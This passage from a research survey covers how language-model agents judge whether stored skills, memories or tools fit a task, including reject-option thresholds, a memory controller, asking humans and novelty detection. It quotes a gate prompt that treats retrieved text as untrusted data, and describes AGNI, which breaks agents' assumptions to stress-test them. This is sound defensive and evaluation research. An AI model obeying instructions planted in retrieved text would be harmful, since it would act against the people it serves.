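Skill-V also tests its contracts against results, which corresponds to the revise step. After a run $\tau$, it computes

$$q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, m_j(\tau)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if the run meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion, and the sums cover all applicable contracts. A run passes if $q$ is at least 0.7 and it breaks no mandatory criterion. If a run passes but the task fails, a contract may be too loose. In one case, the contract for a counting skill accepted a run that had collected one object out of the required two, and the revised contract counts distinct objects. If a run fails the criteria but the task succeeds, a contract may be too strict. Another contract treated any action repeated twice in a row as a loop, and the revision raised the limit to three.

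A language model proposes these revisions, and the system tests them by replaying stored runs. It accepts a revision only if the new criteria match the real outcomes at least as well as the old ones on three measures, including the share of successful runs wrongly rejected. With this test, the system made 10 revisions and the agent succeeded in 95.3% of tasks, compared with 46 revisions and 75.0% without it.

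### Procedures for opposite goals

*STRATA* has two defences against the failure in ScienceWorld, where Hermes followed a procedure for the opposite goal and scored −100. The first is a match score that includes more than meaning:

$$s = 0.40\,c + 0.25\,i + 0.30\,J + 0.05\,\ell$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity between the task and the entry's content, $i$ is the cosine similarity between the task and the entry's stated purpose, and $\ell$ measures shared words. $J$ is the number of application, operation and object tags that the task and the entry share, divided by the number of distinct tags in either. If no entry scores at least 0.35, the agent receives no memory.

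Suppose the task is to cool tin until it solidifies, with the tags "cool" and "tin". An entry on melting tin has the tags "heat" and "tin". The task and the entry share one of three distinct tags, so $J = 1/3$. With $c = 0.9$, $i = 0.8$ and $\ell = 0.6$, the entry scores 0.69, far above the minimum. An entry on solidifying lead, tagged "cool" and "lead", would be a better guide, but its $J$ is also 1/3 because an opposite operation lowers $J$ no more than a different object does.

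The second defence is the contrast edge, the link that brings up an opposing entry together with a warning. It depends only on the operations. The objects need not match, because a procedure for melting lead can also mislead an agent that has to freeze tin. The table shows results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro (WebArena is a set of tasks on simulated websites):

| | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
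| Full system | 96.7 | 98.6 | 45.6 |
| Contrast edges placed by hand | 89.8 | 95.4 | 44.9 |
| No contrast edges | 78.7 | 89.5 | 43.8 |
| No tags in the score | 80.3 | 89.1 | 35.7 |
| No memory | 80.6 | 84.0 | 34.4 |

Without contrast edges, the system did slightly worse on ScienceWorld than an agent with no memory, though ScienceWorld has only 23 tasks and scores there varied considerably between runs. The edges made little difference on WebArena, where few tasks involve opposite operations.

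The system's designers supplied its list of opposite operations, which has two pairs: heat and cool, and create and delete. Neither pair obviously covers the tasks about finding a living thing, which Hermes failed. The list also would not help with the stale migration, because releasing a connection and rerunning a migration are different operations but not opposites.

### Adapting a procedure before reuse

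In case-based reasoning, reusing an old solution often means changing it. MATE, Li and colleagues' system for translating outdated ALFWorld commands, does this without a language model. It deletes the old instructions at the start of a record and splits the rest into triples of prior state, action and observed result. It then replaces an action only if it exactly matches an entry in a fixed translation table, and packs the records into at most 2,048 tokens.

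Without the translation, success with the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 81.3% to 51.5%. A list of only the translated actions used 290 tokens instead of 1,617 and reached 79.1%, which was not significantly different from the full method. Showing the agent the state in which each action had worked therefore had no measurable benefit, even though the agent would look there for an action's preconditions.

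MATE did not help when the records were already in the current format. Success was 76.9% with its version and 79.9% with the unaltered records. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under several constraints, the 72-billion-parameter model produced valid plans for 11.3% of requests with full records and 6.4% with MATE's. An agent should therefore repair an entry only after it finds a mismatch. Repair also can't replace the test of direction, because MATE would still translate a melting procedure if the task were to freeze something.

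### Making the agent record "no match"

A check at the start of a task can't anticipate every later step. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine Before Acting*, repeat it during the task with a system called SkillDreamer. After every five actions, and whenever an attempt fails or the next step is unclear, the agent has to write down its immediate subgoal, the evidence, the capability it needs, a decision and its next action. The decision is one of four labels:

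| Label | Meaning | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| MATCH | A skill covers the needed capability | Loads the skill and follows it |
| PARTIAL_MATCH | A skill covers a necessary part | Loads the skill and uses what applies |
| NO_MATCH | The agent needs help, but no skill covers the need | Divides the subgoal or makes one small attempt of a different kind |
| NO_CAPABILITY_GAP | The current method works without a skill | Continues |

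NO_MATCH signals that no stored skill fits the task. It is useful to keep it separate from NO_CAPABILITY_GAP because the agent loads no skill in either case, but only NO_MATCH calls for caution.

Under the instructions, the agent must also work out what capability it needs from the unsolved problem, not from the action it has already planned. With the stale migration, it should describe the need as "find out why the write failed", which leaves the cause open, because "release the lock" leads to the wrong entry.

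On 84 executable tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a pass rate of 27.5% without skills, 37.1% with skills from an ordinary search and 41.4% with SkillDreamer. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 46.8%, 48.1% and 50.6%. SkillDreamer's search, in which a model first describes what a useful skill would look like and the system then looks for similar ones, added 1.4 points over the ordinary search for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GPT-5.5. The repeated check added another 2.9 points (about two tasks) for DeepSeek and 0.9 (about one task) for GPT-5.5. It had a larger effect on how often DeepSeek loaded any skill, which rose from 54.8% to 77.4% of runs.

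These results don't measure whether the labels were right. Every task in the test had at least one suitable skill in the library, so NO_MATCH could be correct only when the search had missed that skill or when no skill covered a subgoal. Testing the NO_MATCH label would require tasks for which the library has no suitable skill.

### How skills fail to fit together

A skill can also be relevant but incompatible with the other skills that the agent receives. To build the R3-Skill benchmark, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Is Not Document*, drew groups of two or three skills on similar topics and asked a language model whether one realistic request could need them all. The model accepted 56.3% of the pairs and 36.5% of the groups of three. Developers usually discard such rejections, but the researchers kept them and sorted 15,962 by reason:

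| Reason | Share | Explanation or example |
|---|---|---|
| Different domains | 45.9% | Skills from fields that do not overlap |
| Forced combination | 33.9% | Plausible skills that no single request would need |
| Different programming languages | 5.7% | Reliability in Rust and security in Go |
| Same function | 4.4% | Two skills for code review |
| Platforms that exclude each other | 1.9% | Multiplayer games in the Godot engine and legal policies |
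| Different users | 1.2% | – |
| Different levels of detail or business | 0.3% | – |
| No rule matched | 6.7% | – |

These labels concern combinations of skills, so they don't show how often a single skill fails to fit a request. The shares also depend on language. "Forced combination" accounts for 56.0% of rejections when the skills are in English and the request would be in Chinese, but less than 1% when both are in English. Fixed rules assigned the reasons from the model's written explanations, so some of this difference may come from how the explanations were worded.

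The rejections also helped to train a reranker, which reads the request and a skill together. For requests that need several skills, training on the rejections raised how often the reranker placed all of them at the top of its ranking from 29.5% to 33.3%. When the researchers shuffled the rejections between requests, the figure rose only to 29.7%. Training the embedding model on the rejections lowered its score on the same measure from 28.1% to 21.6%. An embedding model gives each skill one position for all requests, so moving a skill away from a request it doesn't suit can also move it away from one it does. Whether a skill applies depends on the request, so a check that reads both is better placed to judge it.

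### When no available tool suits the request

Checking whether a tool suits a request is a simpler version of checking whether a stored procedure applies. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model can turn a request into a correct tool call. Its irrelevance tests offer tools that don't suit the request, so the model should call none of them. Version 4 has 240 of these tests with constructed prompts and 884 with prompts from real users, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026).

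*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests from November 2026 in which Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5% of irrelevance cases, where no available tool fit the request. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 79.0% and Mistral-7B in 46.0%. Llama and Mistral were almost equally accurate when a call was needed (55.5% and 54.5%), so accuracy at calling tools does not predict how often a model correctly abstains. All three are small open models, and frontier models may do much better. The researchers excluded a fourth model because the scoring program couldn't read its calls and counted them as abstentions, which inflated its abstention rate to 97.5%.

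Training a model to decline when a tool is missing may not carry over to these tests. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, a model trained this way declined 180 of the 240 constructed prompts, the same number as a comparison model. On the prompts from real users, it declined 586, while the comparison model declined 656.

A high irrelevance score also doesn't prove that a model recognises a missing tool. The scoring instructions in *UniACE* (2026), which reuses the BFCL cases, accept either a refusal or a direct answer, as long as the model calls no unsuitable tool. *AgentAbstain* (2026) is stricter. When the available tools can't complete a task, the agent must acknowledge the gap, and a workaround presented as a complete solution counts as a failure. In November 2024, BFCL's own multi-turn tests stopped scoring whether the model holds back when a function or information is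 missing. They now score whether it succeeds once it receives what was missing, as *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) documents.

The irrelevant tools in a test can also be too easy to reject. In most existing tests, the request's details don't fit the tool's inputs, so a model can pass by noticing that mismatch. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) gives a harder example, in which a user asks about PlayStation games and the tool looks up Nintendo Switch games. The title of a game would fit the tool's input field, but the tool can't answer the question.

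*When2Call* (2025) uses closer mismatches between requests and tools, and requires the model to choose the right response, such as admitting that it can't help, instead of just making no call. It reports that large models struggled with this test when BFCL's irrelevance test was already close to saturation, and that simple training on its data could make models too reluctant to call tools. The test dates from April 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

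### Relevant skills left unloaded

Agents can also overlook a skill that fits. In Anthropic's Agent Skills format, the agent first sees only each skill's name and description, and opens the full file if it judges the skill relevant. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Lost in Implicit Routing* on 82 tasks with known relevant skills. They kept those skills installed and added irrelevant ones.

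When the library contained no irrelevant skills, three open models loaded 73.6% of the relevant skills on average. With 1,000 irrelevant skills added, they loaded 27.4%, and the share of runs in which they loaded no skill rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. They seldom loaded a wrong skill instead. The right skill was still in the library, so if a developer treated "no skill loaded" as a sign that nothing applied, about half of the runs with 1,000 irrelevant skills would produce false alarms.

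Success rates understated the problem because the agents could often solve tasks without the skill. The share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts fell only from 51.6% to 38.6%. On a subset of 37 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 64.9% to 62.2%, even though the share of relevant skills it loaded fell from 81.3% to 30.9%.

The models could still recognise the right skills. They selected 73.9% of the relevant ones when their only job was to choose from a list that also contained 1,000 irrelevant skills. In a smaller experiment with ten tasks, agents loaded 18.6% of the relevant skills when the irrelevant ones were visible. This rose to 63.9% when the researchers replaced the irrelevant entries with meaningless text of about the same length, so the length of the list was not the main reason agents failed to load relevant skills. Hiding only the descriptions had almost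 the same effect (63.3%). Telling the agent to consider its skills before starting work helped less (44.6%).

Selecting skills in a separate step before the task works better than leaving the choice to the agent during the task. With 100 irrelevant skills in the library, having a language model first choose up to five skills raised the share of relevant skills loaded from 53.3% to 73.0%, and the share of tasks solved from 49.4% to 54.9%. For larger libraries, the best method was to search with several queries and have a model choose from the results. However, a fixed selection can leave out a skill that the agent needs later. Because every library in these tests contained the relevant skills, the results also don't show whether a selector would return an empty list when nothing fits. The version that used only embedding search could not return an empty list, because it always returned five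 skills.

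## Deciding whether to use a match, withhold it or ask

The checks described so far give an agent evidence about whether an entry fits, but rarely certainty. Whether the agent should use the entry therefore depends on how much harm each mistake could do. A doubtful note may be good enough for formatting a report but not for deleting records from a database.

### Chow's rule

The standard way to turn a probability into such a decision comes from a 1970 paper by Chow, which *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits with the cost-based model of a classifier that can decline to answer. Let $p$ be the probability that a match is right, $C_e$ the cost of acting on a wrong match and $C_r$ the cost of rejecting a match. Acting on a right match costs nothing. Using the match then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_e$, while rejecting it always costs $C_r$, so the agent should use the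 match when

$$(1-p)\,C_e < C_r \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

Suppose a wrong fix takes 60 minutes to undo, and working without the stored note takes 12 extra minutes. The threshold for using the note is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. If the wrong fix took ten hours to undo, the threshold would be 98%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of the rule in which the penalty for rejection can vary from case to case. For an agent, the penalty for rejecting a match might be higher at night, when nobody is available to help.

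The agent only needs to know whether $p$ is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at a threshold of 80%, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. But a cosine similarity of 0.82 does not mean an 82% chance that the entry fits, so the agent can't compare the similarity directly with the threshold.

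DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that a constant bias in the estimate, which has the same effect as moving the threshold, raises the expected loss. If an agent overestimates $p$ by 15 percentage points, a threshold of 80% lets through matches that are only 65% likely to be right. In the example above, using such a match loses 21 minutes on average, compared with 12 for rejecting it. When the errors differ between classes, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class. A developer could similarly set different thresholds for facts and for repair procedures.

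### A controller between the search and the agent

RSCB-MC, Iscan's controller for coding agents, applies this kind of reasoning to stored fixes. It is a contextual bandit, a program that repeatedly picks one of several actions based on a description of the situation and learns from the resulting reward. It picks an action after the search returns candidates and before the agent sees any of them.

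The store records each problem at three levels. A pattern describes a symptom and a type of root cause in general terms. A variant gives the fix for a particular setting, along with the commands, file paths and stack traces (lists of the function calls that led to an error) typical of that setting. An episode records one failure, including whether the fix worked. Two faults with the same error message can therefore have separate records, and the controller can compare more than the message.

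It describes each situation with 16 features, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Match scores | Best score, second-best score, the gap between them, entropy of the scores, number of candidates |
| Structure | Confidence that the failure is of the same family; overlap in named entities, commands, paths and stack traces |
| Feedback | Memories rejected in this session; past acceptance rate and past false-match rate in similar situations |
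| Cost | Estimated delay, estimated length of the memory in tokens, room left in the prompt |

The controller then chooses one of seven actions:

| Action | Does memory reach the agent? |
|---|---|
| Continue without memory | No |
| Pass on the best-matching fix | Yes |
| Pass on a short summary of the top three | Yes |
| Use only highly specific evidence | Yes |
| Retrieve more broadly | Yes |
| Abstain, explicitly declining to reuse memory because the evidence is unsafe | No |
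| Ask for clarification or feedback first | No |

To choose, it estimates for each action $a$ the expected reward $\hat R$, the probability of a false match $\hat p_{fp}$ and the cost $\hat c$, and combines them into

$$S(a) = \hat R(a) - \mu\,\hat p_{fp}(a) - \lambda_c\,\hat c(a)$$

where $\mu$ and $\lambda_c$ set how much risk and cost count. The working version adds terms for past experience with each action and for trying out rarely used ones. It takes the action with the highest score, unless a safety rule replaces an unsafe use of memory with one of the first or sixth actions in the table.

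After each decision, the controller receives the reward

$$r = 2V + A + 0.5\,C - 4F - R - 0.001\,L - 0.01\,T$$

The variables for a verified fix ($V$), an accepted memory ($A$), a correct abstention ($C$), a false match ($F$) and a rejected memory ($R$) are each 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. $L$ is the delay and $T$ the token cost. Iscan deliberately made the penalty for a false match larger than the reward for a verified fix. A wrong fix can take the project further from repair, while an agent that misses a useful memory can still reason from the current evidence.

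### The break-even point

Leaving out delay and tokens, withholding memory has the higher expected reward when

$$4p_f + p_r + 0.5\,p_c > 2p_v + p_a$$

where each $p$ is the probability of the corresponding event. To turn this into a single threshold, suppose that a right match is both verified and accepted, so it earns 2 + 1 = 3, and that a wrong match is both false and rejected, so it costs 4 + 1 = 5. If the match is right with probability $p$, using it earns $3p - 5(1-p)$ on average. Withholding it earns 0.5 if the match was wrong and nothing otherwise, or $0.5(1-p)$ on average. Using the match pays when

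$$3p - 5(1-p) > 0.5(1-p) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \frac{5.5}{8.5} \approx 65\%$$

Raising the false-match penalty from 4 to 8 moves the break-even point to 9.5/12.5, or 76%. A penalty of 1 lowers it to 45%, so the agent should use some matches that are more likely to be wrong than right.

The length of the memory can matter as much as the penalty. If $T$ counts individual tokens, using a full record of about 350 tokens subtracts 3.5 points, more than the 3 points a correct match adds. Under these weights, the agent should never use such a record, however well it fits.

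However, the controller does not compute $p$ and compare it with 65%. Iscan tried four penalties between 1 and 8 and warns that changing a penalty's size may not change the controller's choices unless it also changes the sign or category of the feedback. A developer who doubles the penalty might therefore get lower reported rewards but the same behaviour.

### Tests on recorded cases

| | Plain retrieval | Retrieval with an abstention rule | Simpler risk-sensitive bandit | RSCB-MC |
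|---|---|---|---|---|
| False matches on 32 hard negatives | 75.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False matches in replay | 17.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Success in replay | 50.0% | 35.0% | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| Verified fixes in replay | 25.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 25.0% |

RSCB-MC did no better on the hard negatives than a plain abstention rule. The correct action in all 32 cases was to withhold, so a program that always refused would also have had a perfect score. In the mixed 56-case test described earlier, the cautious setting refused every case, including those the store covered.

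The replay, which covered 40 recorded events in each of two runs, is more informative. RSCB-MC succeeded more often than plain retrieval, but safe abstentions counted as successes, and both had the same share of verified fixes. RSCB-MC beat the simpler bandit by two decisions out of 80.

Iscan also removed parts of the controller one at a time. Without the actions that withhold memory, false matches rose from 0% to 17.5%, the same rate as plain retrieval. Removing either the contextual bandit or the risk-sensitive objective left false matches at 0% and lowered total reward only slightly, from −31.7 to about −33.8. In this test, the option to withhold memory mattered far more than how the controller chose when to do so.

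The test used no live language model. Labels prepared in advance determined whether each action succeeded, so the results don't show whether a real agent would repair more faults with the controller. The decision itself can be fast, as 95% of another 200 decisions took less than about a third of a millisecond.

In another of Iscan's estimates, whether to use a hint depends on the weight given to risk. A short hint raised expected success from 60.8% to 74.5% but carried a 12% risk of misleading the agent. Overall utility was 48.6% with the hint and 60.8% without memory. These figures fit a formula that subtracts about two points of utility for each point of risk. If it subtracted less than one, the hint would have the higher utility.

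### Learning when guidance helps

A system can also use the agent's results to learn when to hold back, without a fixed penalty for false matches. In *Mem-π*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model that reads the task and the current state of the environment, then either writes short guidance for the agent or abstains. The model first learns from a bank of past hints, and at run time it generates guidance instead of retrieving one of those hints.

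In the second stage of training, the agent attempts each task once without guidance and several times with different guidance. If $V_{\text{abs}}$ is the reward without guidance and $V_{\text{gen}}$ the average reward with it, the training signal for the decision is

$$\Delta = V_{\text{abs}} - V_{\text{gen}}$$

Suppose the agent succeeds without guidance but succeeds in only three of five attempts with it. Ignoring a small penalty for length, $\Delta = 1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, and training makes the model more likely to abstain in that situation. If $\Delta$ is negative, training favours giving guidance, especially the guidance that led to success. The task reward is either 1 or 0, so a failed attempt that wasted a few minutes counts the same as one that damaged the project.

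On WebArena, a test with simulated websites, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 27.1% of tasks without memory, 31.4% with one retrieved hint and 43.1% with Mem-π. After the first stage alone, when the model always gave guidance, success was 35.0%. The second stage improved both the guidance and the decision whether to give it, so abstention accounts for only part of the difference between 35.0% and 43.1%. When the researchers trained the model without guaranteeing a comparison between guidance and abstention, success was 38.3%.

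Retrieval also caused the agent to fail ten tasks that it solved both without memory and with Mem-π. In one, the user wanted the best storage for 40 game cards, and the retrieved hint narrowed the search to one type of case. Mem-π abstained on this task, and the agent searched more broadly.

Mem-π abstained on about 71% of the easiest tasks and 13% of the hardest. The researchers report gains of 1.3 percentage points in the easiest group and 9.7 in the hardest. (The overall gain was 16 points, which is impossible if no group gained more than 9.7, so the breakdown must come from different runs or a different calculation.) The pattern suggests that the model has mainly learned when the agent needs help rather than whether past experience fits. Novel cases are often hard, and Mem-π usually gives guidance on hard tasks. No stored entry accompanies that guidance, so the agent can't check where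 it came from.

The gate in *PATH-Bench* by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tests fit more directly. Before each task, one call to a language model compares everything the agent has retrieved with the task, then keeps the retrieved text unchanged, replaces it with a summary of the useful parts or ignores it. The model's instructions are to treat the retrieved text as untrusted data and not to keep it merely because it doesn't conflict with the task. The summary is temporary, so a bad one doesn't alter the store.

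The researchers tested the gate with three memory systems on coding and tool-use tasks. Each agent worked through a long history of other tasks, either mostly helpful or mostly harmful as examples for a particular test task, and retried the test task at intervals. The researchers measured forgetting as the average amount by which these later scores fell below the score after a short helpful warm-up. The gate reduced forgetting in all 12 combinations of memory system, task type and history, by 0.5 to 16.8 percentage points.

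But the gate lowered average performance in four of the 12. The largest losses were 2.2 and 3.3 points for AutoSkill on coding tasks, where it had the highest average performance of the eight systems before the gate was added. AutoSkill already selects which skills to pass on, so a second filter may have removed useful ones. The gate's prompt also doesn't include how harmful a wrong decision would be, so a developer has no direct way to make the gate stricter for dangerous tasks.

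A strict confidence gate can help mainly by withholding retrieved records. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026) reports a 12-question test in which an agent scored 0.63 with a generated map of the project. Adding records of past episodes reduced the score to 0.29, and a confidence gate raised it to 0.50 by letting through only one of the 12 retrievals.

### Continuing alone or gathering information

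An agent that withholds a match has four main fallbacks: continue without memory, gather more information, ask a person or stop. Continuing without memory takes no extra step, but the agent loses the help that a correct match would have given. That loss is small when the agent usually solves such tasks alone. However, the agent can still reach the same wrong diagnosis by itself.

Gathering information is often better than using or withholding the match. With Iscan's weights and a match that is 60% likely to be right, using it earns an average of −0.2 points and withholding it earns 0.2. If a check can reliably show whether the match is right, the agent earns 3 points in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the rest, or 2.0 on average. The check is worth doing if its penalty is less than 1.8 points. When the match is 95% likely to be right, the same check is worth less than 0.3 points. Checks are worth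 most near the break-even point, where using and withholding earn the same average. None of RSCB-MC's seven actions runs a diagnostic command, such as reading the version of the database tables to rule out a stale migration.

Searching again is another way to gather information, but each failed search makes the next one less promising. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that lacks a fact which may or may not be in its records. If the fact is there with probability $p$, and a search finds a recorded fact with probability $\alpha$, the chance that the next search succeeds after $k$ failures is

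$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If every earlier search has failed, the second has a 21% chance, the third 14% and the sixth only 2%. After five failures, the probability that the records contain the fact falls from 60% to about 4%, so repeated failure is evidence that the case is novel.

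An agent that has already asked a person, and has no other work to do, should keep searching while that person is unavailable as long as

$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c$$

Here $c$ is the penalty for a search, $\eta$ the penalty for getting an answer from the person, $w$ the penalty for each period of delay and $a$ the chance that the person is available in a given period. With $c = 0.1$, $\eta = w = 1$ and $a = 0.5$, the agent should stop after five failures.

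Two of the model's assumptions often fail for an agent's store. One is that searches are independent, but a second search with nearly the same query returns nearly the same entries. The other is that the agent can tell when a search has succeeded, but it may mistake a false match for the missing fact.

### Asking a person

A question interrupts the person and takes time to answer, and the agent may have to wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* counts these burdens separately and finds that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner. In one example, an agent with nothing else to do should search its records first and ask only if that fails, so the person answers half the time. If the agent also has one unit of work that doesn't depend on the answer, it should ask at once and work while the person replies. If the person isn't available, it searches its records and withdraws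 the question if it finds the answer. The person then answers 75% of the time, but the total burden is lower than if the agent searched first, so counting how rarely an agent asks is a poor way to judge it.

When several agents share one person, the best order for answering their questions depends on every question waiting. Suppose task A is urgent but has a 75% chance of being resolved by a search, while task B is less urgent and has only a 10% chance. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should instead answer B while A's agent searches, because the search will probably resolve A and leave the person free for the third task. In simulations, a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other had 18–31% lower costs on average than three standard rules. The policy assumes that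 the probabilities are known and that people always answer correctly.

Agents also have to recognise when they need to ask a question. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 programming and database tasks from which people had removed or obscured several necessary details. A simulated person supplied a detail if the agent asked about it. On the database tasks, four leading models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to decide what to ask.

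The benchmark scores the questions by combining precision $P$, the share of questions that concern a real gap, with recall $R$, the share of gaps that the agent resolves:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. The best Ask-F1 in the paper was 57.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks. Scale Labs lists higher benchmark scores for newer models, including 79.7 for Muse Wonder 1.0 and 65.3 for GPT-6 Astra.

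Models also differ in how much risk they accept before asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and let them either act on it or hand the decision to a person. The researchers estimated that GPT-5-mini would hand over half its decisions at 53% accuracy and GPT-5-nano at 91%, while two models would hand over more than half even at 100%. Size and model family did not predict a model's threshold.

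The researchers then told the models that an error was four times as bad as asking, which makes a 75% chance of being correct the right threshold. With this information and more reasoning, GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 87.1% of cases, up from 64.7%. A smaller model trained to write out this calculation made almost no errors, but its accuracy fell to about 84% when the researchers no longer told it how reliable the prediction was. Estimating that probability is harder than the arithmetic, which is easy to teach and which a developer can also put in ordinary code.

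An agent can also hand the task to a stronger model, which uses more computing but doesn't interrupt anyone. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), the weaker model updates an estimate of its own chance of success as it works and hands over when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. This method also depends on a well-calibrated estimate. If the missing fact is a private project setting, the stronger model may not have it either.

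Stopping is the safest choice when nobody is available and the next step can't be undone. It leaves the task unfinished and may delay work that depends on it. The agent can reduce both problems by first finishing the parts that don't depend on the missing information.

### What to tell the person

A flag reporting only that the system has no answer can still influence a decision. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. For diagnoses the AI got wrong, one group saw its predictions and another saw the message "the model defers to you".

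| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld, with the message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones than they did without AI. They may have taken the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had, although the study was too small to compare these groups reliably. Someone who reads "no matching entry" from an agent could similarly conclude that there is no known danger.

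Showing people the rejected answer can also make their judgments less accurate. In an experiment with wildlife-conservation data, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that people judged more accurately when they learned that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. This suggests that an agent should begin with what it has observed, and that if it mentions the nearest stored fix, it should also explain why it doubts that fix.

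The number of flags matters as well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. The memory system in *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) stays silent by default because readers learn to skim its messages. To decide whether to stay silent, it first runs the tests that need the least computation. When novel cases are rare, most flags can be false, so an agent should try checks that need little computation before it interrupts anyone.

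A useful flag gives the person enough information to answer without repeating the agent's work. For example, an agent might write, "The deployment fails with a permissions error. The nearest note is for version 2 of the tool, and this project uses version 4. I have checked that the account is active and have changed nothing. Which role should the account have in version 4?" Here the agent separates what it has observed from what it doesn't know, explains why it rejected the note and asks for one specific fact.

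## Noticing a misfit after the task has begun

An agent can check a stored procedure carefully before using it and still be wrong, because a change in the environment may not show up in either the request or the procedure. The request looks familiar and the procedure suits it, so the agent learns that something is different only when a command fails or returns an odd result.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, use the term environmental novelty for a change in the environment that leaves the task the same but breaks an assumption behind a method that used to work. Suppose an agent has always saved its results in the directory /workspace. The instructions don't mention that the directory is writable, and the agent has never had a reason to check. If the directory becomes read-only, the record of an earlier run still matches the request perfectly,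 but the last step in that record, saving the results, no longer works.

More formally, a task consists of an instruction $I$, an environment $E$ and a grader $G$, a program that checks the outcome. A successful run $\tau$ depends on a set of assumptions $\mathcal{A}(\tau, E)$. A novelty changes $E$ into $E'$, where one of those assumptions is false, while $I$ and $G$ stay the same. Whether a change counts as a novelty depends on the agent's method as well as the task, so the read-only directory is not a novelty for an agent that saves its results elsewhere.

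Acting can also expose a misfit that was there from the start. In the stale migration case, if the agent releases the connection and the write still fails, there is little reason left to think the locked-database entry applies.

### Research on open worlds

The problem is older than language-model agents. In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Langley (2019) describes an underwater vehicle that enters a new region, where unfamiliar kelp can foul its propellers and chemicals from a volcanic vent can degrade its batteries. He proposes that such a system needs four separate parts to perform the task, compare observations with expectations, diagnose the cause of a mismatch, and repair the faulty knowledge. The system also has to learn from little experience, because a vehicle at sea can't repeat its mission a million times.

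Langley drew on Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a programme that the US military's research agency announced in February 2019 (DARPA, 2019). The programme began that November and was due to run until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020).

Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, built an agent along these lines for a simulation similar to Minecraft. It plans with explicit preconditions and effects, so it can predict the result of each action. In the notation of classical planning, if the agent runs procedure $p$ in state $s$, it expects

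$$\hat{s} = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(p)) \cup \mathrm{add}(p)$$

The agent then handles a change in three steps:

1. **Detect.** It compares $\hat{s}$ with the state it observes. A difference counts as a novelty, as does a failed action or the lack of any plan that reaches the goal.
2. **Characterise.** It records which facts and actions are involved. A novelty can make the goal unreachable with the agent's present knowledge, make an action fail, offer a shorter route or have no useful effect.
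3. **Accommodate.** If only some of the expected effects appear, the agent corrects its knowledge and plans again. If none appear, it looks for missing preconditions, tries other known actions and may learn a new way to perform the failed one by trial and error.

The agent explores at length only when a novelty threatens the task, since many differences are irrelevant. Goel and colleagues report that it completed tasks despite changes that a separate evaluation team hid from the developers. However, the method relies on a written list of what every action requires and does. A language-model agent rarely has such a list, and most of its assumptions are implicit in its training and its records of past runs.

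### How AGNI breaks an assumption

Singh and colleagues built AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) to test how language-model agents cope. It works with terminal tasks, which an agent solves by typing commands. A random change might have no effect on the agent's method or might make the task impossible, so AGNI starts from runs that succeeded:

1. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one run succeeds.
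2. The model reads the runs and lists the assumptions behind them, with evidence for each. They concern what the agent sees, which tools it has, what it may do and how the system behaves.
3. It proposes changes that would each break one assumption.
4. It builds the changed environment and writes an adapted solution. AGNI keeps the change only if the adapted solution passes the grader and the original solution fails.
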